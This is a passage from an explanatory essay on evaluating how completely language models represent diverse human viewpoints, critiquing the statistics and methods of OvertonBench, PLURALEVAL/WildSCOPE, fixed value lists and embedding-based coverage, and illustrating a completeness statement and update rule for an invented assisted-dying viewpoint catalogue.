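Some of the groups are tiny. The project's poster shows groups of 49, 3 and 8 people for a question about limiting carbon emissions. The full results list four groups for this question. o4-mini's weighted score of 0.803 equals 49/61, which implies 61 participants, so the fourth group must have a single member. On the death penalty question, DeepSeek R1 covered four of the nine viewpoints. Together these account for 6.6% of the 61 participants, which is four people, so at least four of the nine groups have a single member.

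Four views had only one holder each among 61 people, which implies a missing mass of at least 6.6% by the Good-Turing estimate. However, the software starts a new group whenever someone's votes are far from those of every existing group, and a participant may have voted on only ten statements. Some of the people alone in a group may hold a rare view, while others may hold a common view but have voted unusually. The researchers could find out which by reading what those people wrote.

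Small groups also make the scores unstable. If all three members of the second climate group rate an answer 4, the model covers their viewpoint, but if one of them rates it 3, the average falls to 3.67 and the model loses a quarter of its score on that question. The same change by one of the 49 people in the largest group would lower their average by only 0.02.

The admission rule also varies between questions. For each question, the software tried minimum group sizes of one, three and five, and kept the settings that separated the groups best. With 60 respondents, those sizes are prevalence floors of 1.7%, 5% and 8.3%. A view with three holders could therefore be listed as a separate viewpoint on one question and merged into a larger group on another.

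### What a score of 0.39 means

The low scores show that most of the groups did not feel well represented by a typical answer from these eight models. Undiscovered views are unlikely to overturn that finding. Larger groups tended to give slightly higher ratings, so if that pattern extends to rarer views, adding the missing ones would probably lower the scores a little further.

People may mark an answer down for also presenting their opponents' case, so the scores do not show that the models left out 60% of the views. Poole-Dayan and colleagues define a viewpoint as covered if a majority of its holders feel represented, but averaging the ratings can give a different result. If six of ten holders rate an answer 5 and the other four rate it 2, the average is 3.8, so the viewpoint counts as missing although most of its holders were fully satisfied. When the researchers tried thresholds from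 3.6 to 4.0, the top three models stayed the same. Lower ranks changed more, with a typical rank correlation of 0.64 between the new rankings and the original. For eight models, that means about five of the 28 pairs switched order.

It is also unclear how high a score could go. The maximum is 1.0, but the answer that achieves it on the poster is hypothetical, and perhaps no single text could satisfy people on every side of the death penalty. The pooled figure of 0.69 doesn't show what one answer could score, because each group could pick its favourite from eight separate answers, and combining them might please fewer people. If a few people wrote balanced answers and the participants rated them alongside the models', readers would know whether 0.39 is poor or close to what a careful writer can manage.

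The models are also old now. Poole-Dayan and colleagues built an automated version to test newer ones. In it, Gemini 2.5 Pro predicts how each participant would rate an answer, based on what that person wrote and how they rated other answers. On the political questions, Grok-4 scored 0.35, GPT-5.1 scored 0.33 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.19.

The evidence for these predictions is weaker than the reported rank correlation of 0.88 suggests. To calculate it, the researchers replaced the human ratings of one model at a time and kept those of the other seven, so most of each ranking had little room to change. Comparing all eight predicted scores with the eight human ones gives a correlation of about 0.26. Much of the disagreement comes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the automated judge placed first and people placed seventh. Without that model, the correlation is 0.68. Developers could use the automated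 version to decide which models to test with people, but not as a substitute for those tests.

### PLURALEVAL and WildSCOPE

Mundada and colleagues published *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* at the 2026 meeting of ACL, a computational linguistics conference. They build their catalogues from existing discussions. Their dataset, WildSCOPE, contains about 1,200 threads from three Reddit communities, two that discuss economics and politics and one where people ask whether they behaved badly in a personal dispute. Their method, PLURALEVAL, splits the comments in a thread into single claims, groups claims that express the same opinion and summarises each group. The summaries become the catalogue for that thread, and a language model judges which of them an answer implies.

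The main finding is that coverage falls when users state a belief, and the views that disappear are mainly the ones they disagree with. In a related test, models had to pick the more popular of two opinions from a thread. According to the published replies to reviewers, GPT-4.1 was right 77.4% of the time with a neutral prompt and 71.2% when the prompt included a belief.

A coverage score may depend on how the prompt is worded, however good the catalogue. Suppose a model represents seven of the nine catalogued views when someone asks, "Should assisted dying be legal?" It may give fewer of the reasons against to someone who writes, "My father is dying and I think he should have the choice. Should it be legal?" A report should therefore give the exact prompt and, ideally, a second score for prompts that state a belief.

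Reddit threads do poorly on several of the audit questions. One reviewer pointed out that Reddit's users are disproportionately male and ideologically skewed, and Mundada and colleagues agreed to describe their results as specific to the platform. Threads also have no natural stopping rule, because they end when people lose interest, whether or not they have run out of views. Votes are a poor measure of how common a view is, since one person can upvote several opposing comments and early comments tend to collect more votes.

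Matching is another weakness. Mundada and colleagues had two people check 100 of the judge's decisions, and the judge agreed with them 80% of the time. Most of its errors were lenient, meaning that it matched opinions on the same topic that were subtly different. The sample was balanced between classes. If that means the judge had marked half of the pairs as matches, as many as 20 of those 50 matches (40%) could have been wrong. Mundada and colleagues argue that comparisons between models are still valid because the leniency affects every model, but that holds only if all the models are equally vague. A model that writes "some people worry about abuse" gains more from a lenient judge than one that explains who might put pressure on whom.

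Another reviewer objected that part of the study counts the views covered across several answers from the same model, while a user normally sees one answer. If a model mentions a view in 20% of its answers, there is an 89% chance that at least one of ten answers includes it, but a user who asks once has only a 20% chance of seeing it. Either figure is useful if the report says which one it gives.

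The reviewers also wanted evidence that people see higher-scoring answers as more pluralistic. Mundada and colleagues replied that this would be hard to test, because annotators would need to know every view in the crowd to judge coverage. OvertonBench avoids this difficulty by asking each person only about their own view. The same method could work here if the researchers showed answers to people who had commented in a thread and asked whether their opinion was included.

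Near-duplicates are also still a concern. Annotators preferred this method's groups to those of an established alternative 65.5% of the time, which is an improvement but doesn't measure how many duplicates are left.

### Lists fixed in advance

Some evaluations start from an existing list. Poole-Dayan and colleagues describe two of these. Modular Pluralism (2024) is a method that combines several language models to represent different communities, and VITAL (2025) is a dataset for testing pluralism in health care. Both take their values from ValuePrism, the machine-generated collection described earlier, and a program checks whether an answer implies each value. In both studies, people or GPT-4 also judge which of two answers is more pluralistic.

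A fixed list is cheap, and every model faces the same test. But its gaps are fixed too, and in this case no group of people proposed the values in the first place. An audit would have no population to name, no holders to consult and no sample from which to estimate the missing mass. (Nie and colleagues also use a fixed list, but people wrote the opinions in it.)

The check itself can also fail. Poole-Dayan began the OvertonBench project by trying to reproduce this kind of test, but gave up after finding that the program failed on longer texts and on sentences with several claims. An answer about assisted dying could easily contain a sentence like "Many people support it for the terminally ill but worry about pressure on disabled patients", which states two views.

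### Comparing answers with people directly

*Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, by Yang, Wenger and So, compares models' responses to three open-ended tasks with thousands of texts by people, without using a list. The tasks were thinking of uses for a rope, naming ten words as different from each other as possible, and writing Harry Potter fan fiction.

An embedding model turns each text into a point. For every human text, a program measures the distance to the 15th-nearest other human text, and the median of those distances becomes the radius. Coverage is the share of human texts that have at least one model output within that radius. The share of model outputs that lie within the radius of at least one human text serves as the measure of validity.

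These numbers are hard to interpret without a comparison, so Yang and colleagues calculate a human-to-human reference. They draw two separate, equally sized groups of human texts, treat the second as if a model had written it, and measure how much of the first it covers. They repeat this with 50 random divisions and always give the model the same number of texts as each human group.

| Task | Texts in each group | Human-to-human reference | Average for models | Best model |
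|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses for a rope | 2,000 | 0.89 | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Unrelated words | 500 | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Fan fiction | 2,000 | 0.89 | 0.47 | 0.55 |

Even people don't reach 1.0, because some texts resemble nothing in the other group. The average model's 0.47 for fan fiction is therefore about 53% of what an equal number of human texts achieved. (Majer and colleagues used a similar yardstick when they held back some human book reviews for comparison.)

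The reference depends on the size of the groups. When the researchers compared 200 new passages of fan fiction, rather than 2,000, with the same 2,000, human coverage fell from 0.89 to 0.66 and the best model's from 0.55 to 0.35. A score from 200 outputs would therefore look unfairly low next to a reference from 2,000 people. But even the combined outputs of all the models and settings, with ten times as many texts as the human group, covered less than people did on every task.

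The same calculation works for a catalogue. The 60 invented replies about assisted dying contain nine views, with 24, 14, 9, 5, 3, 2, 1, 1 and 1 holders. If the replies are divided at random into two groups of 30, on average about 92% of the people in one group hold a view that someone in the other group also holds. An evaluator who collects 30 short replies from a model, each giving one view, should therefore compare the prevalence-weighted coverage of those replies with 0.92.

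The published gap should be treated with some caution. The human fan fiction consists of excerpts from a fan website, while the models wrote complete short stories to order, so part of the gap may come from the kind of text. The data also don't identify the authors, so the same person's work could appear in both human groups, which would make the reference too high. All five models were fairly small, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, so the scores are weak evidence about the strongest current systems.

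The larger problem for contested questions is deciding what counts as close. Two people and two language models judged a sample of the fan-fiction pairs. On average, they judged that 52% of the pairs counted as covered had clearly similar themes and 32% had clearly similar events. None of the three tasks involves taking sides, so the study does not test whether the method can tell an argument from its rebuttal, a distinction embedding models often miss.

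Researchers using this method don't have to divide views into entries, but someone has to read the uncovered texts to identify the views a model omits. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that their data cannot capture the full range of human variation.

Two abstracts from ICML 2026, another machine learning conference, appear to describe the same study. Both are titled *Where Models Concentrate and Humans Spread* and use the same two measures and the fan-fiction task. One also mentions the human-to-human reference and shares the later paper's subtitle, while the other puts more emphasis on culture. Neither gives any figures of its own, so the two abstracts and the later paper should count as one piece of evidence.

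### A completeness statement for assisted dying

The researchers in the invented study can answer the eight audit questions in less than a page. Suppose they publish their nine views after the survey of 60 adults, before any of the longer interviews, and that they have found extra holders of the commoner views to check the wording. Their statement might read:

> Version 1.0 of this catalogue lists nine perspectives on the question "Should assisted dying be legal?" among adults in one country in the year of the survey. We included every position we found that an adult held for a stated reason. Each entry combines a stance with its main reason. A second team sorted the same replies separately and arrived at six of the same entries. Entry 7, on the risk of pressure, may contain two views. The views come from 60 adults chosen at random, and we stopped at 60 because we had planned that number.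 We have not yet looked for views in small religious communities or among people who avoid hospitals. Three of the nine views came from one person each. We roughly estimate that about 5% of adults hold a view that is not listed, and that there are between 10 and 14 views in total. A view held by 1% of adults had only a 45% chance of appearing. For six entries, five holders in a row accepted the wording unchanged. The other three are provisional, and only the person who gave us each view has checked it. If one model covers up to five more entries than another, that lead could disappear once the missing views are known.

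The statement doesn't include the word "saturation", and it is much weaker than "this catalogue is complete". In the example, twelve views exist and the three missing ones have 1.5% support, so the researchers are right about the total but overestimate the share of people left out. The warning about leads follows from the error formula, because as many as five entries could be missing.

An evaluator with 60 questions can't print a page for each, but a table with one row per question would be enough. Each row would give the number of respondents, entries, entries held by only one respondent, and provisional entries. For OvertonBench, such a table would have shown that at least four of the nine viewpoints on the death penalty were each held by only one respondent.

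### When to reopen the catalogue

Poole-Dayan and colleagues warn that benchmarks must be updated as public debate changes. Several of their political questions, such as those on tariffs and on firing government workers, concern policies that were in the news when they ran the study, and opinions on them may already have changed. Views on the death penalty probably change more slowly. Because opinions change at different rates, it is better to reopen a catalogue when there is evidence that it no longer fits than on a fixed date.

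The researchers should reopen the assisted dying catalogue at once if the law changes, or if any event removes the reason for an entry, as universal access to palliative care would do for the eighth view. They should then return to people who held the affected views and ask what they think now.

Opinion can also shift without any such event, so the researchers need a regular check. Suppose they ask the original question of 100 randomly chosen adults every year, and reopen the catalogue if at least five of them hold a position that matches no entry. The chance of reopening it depends on how many people now hold unlisted views:

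| Adults who hold an unlisted view | Chance of reopening the catalogue |
|---|---|
| 1.5% | 2% |
| 5% | 56% |
| 10% | 98% |

The rule rarely raises a false alarm and almost always detects a large shift, but it could take two or three years to detect a moderate one. Asking more people would speed this up. If fewer than five replies fail to match, the researchers should still contact those people and keep any confirmed views for the next version. If they publish a weighted score, they should also update the prevalence figures each year, because the listed views can become more or less common even if no new ones appear.

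The entries stay fixed only within a version of the catalogue, so the researchers should save every answer and score it again when the catalogue changes. Suppose a model covers five of nine entries in March, a score of 0.56. The researchers then add two views, and in June a newer version of the model covers seven of the eleven, a score of 0.64. The March answer already contained one of the added views, so its score against the new catalogue is six of eleven, or 0.55. The newer model therefore covers only one more view than the old one.
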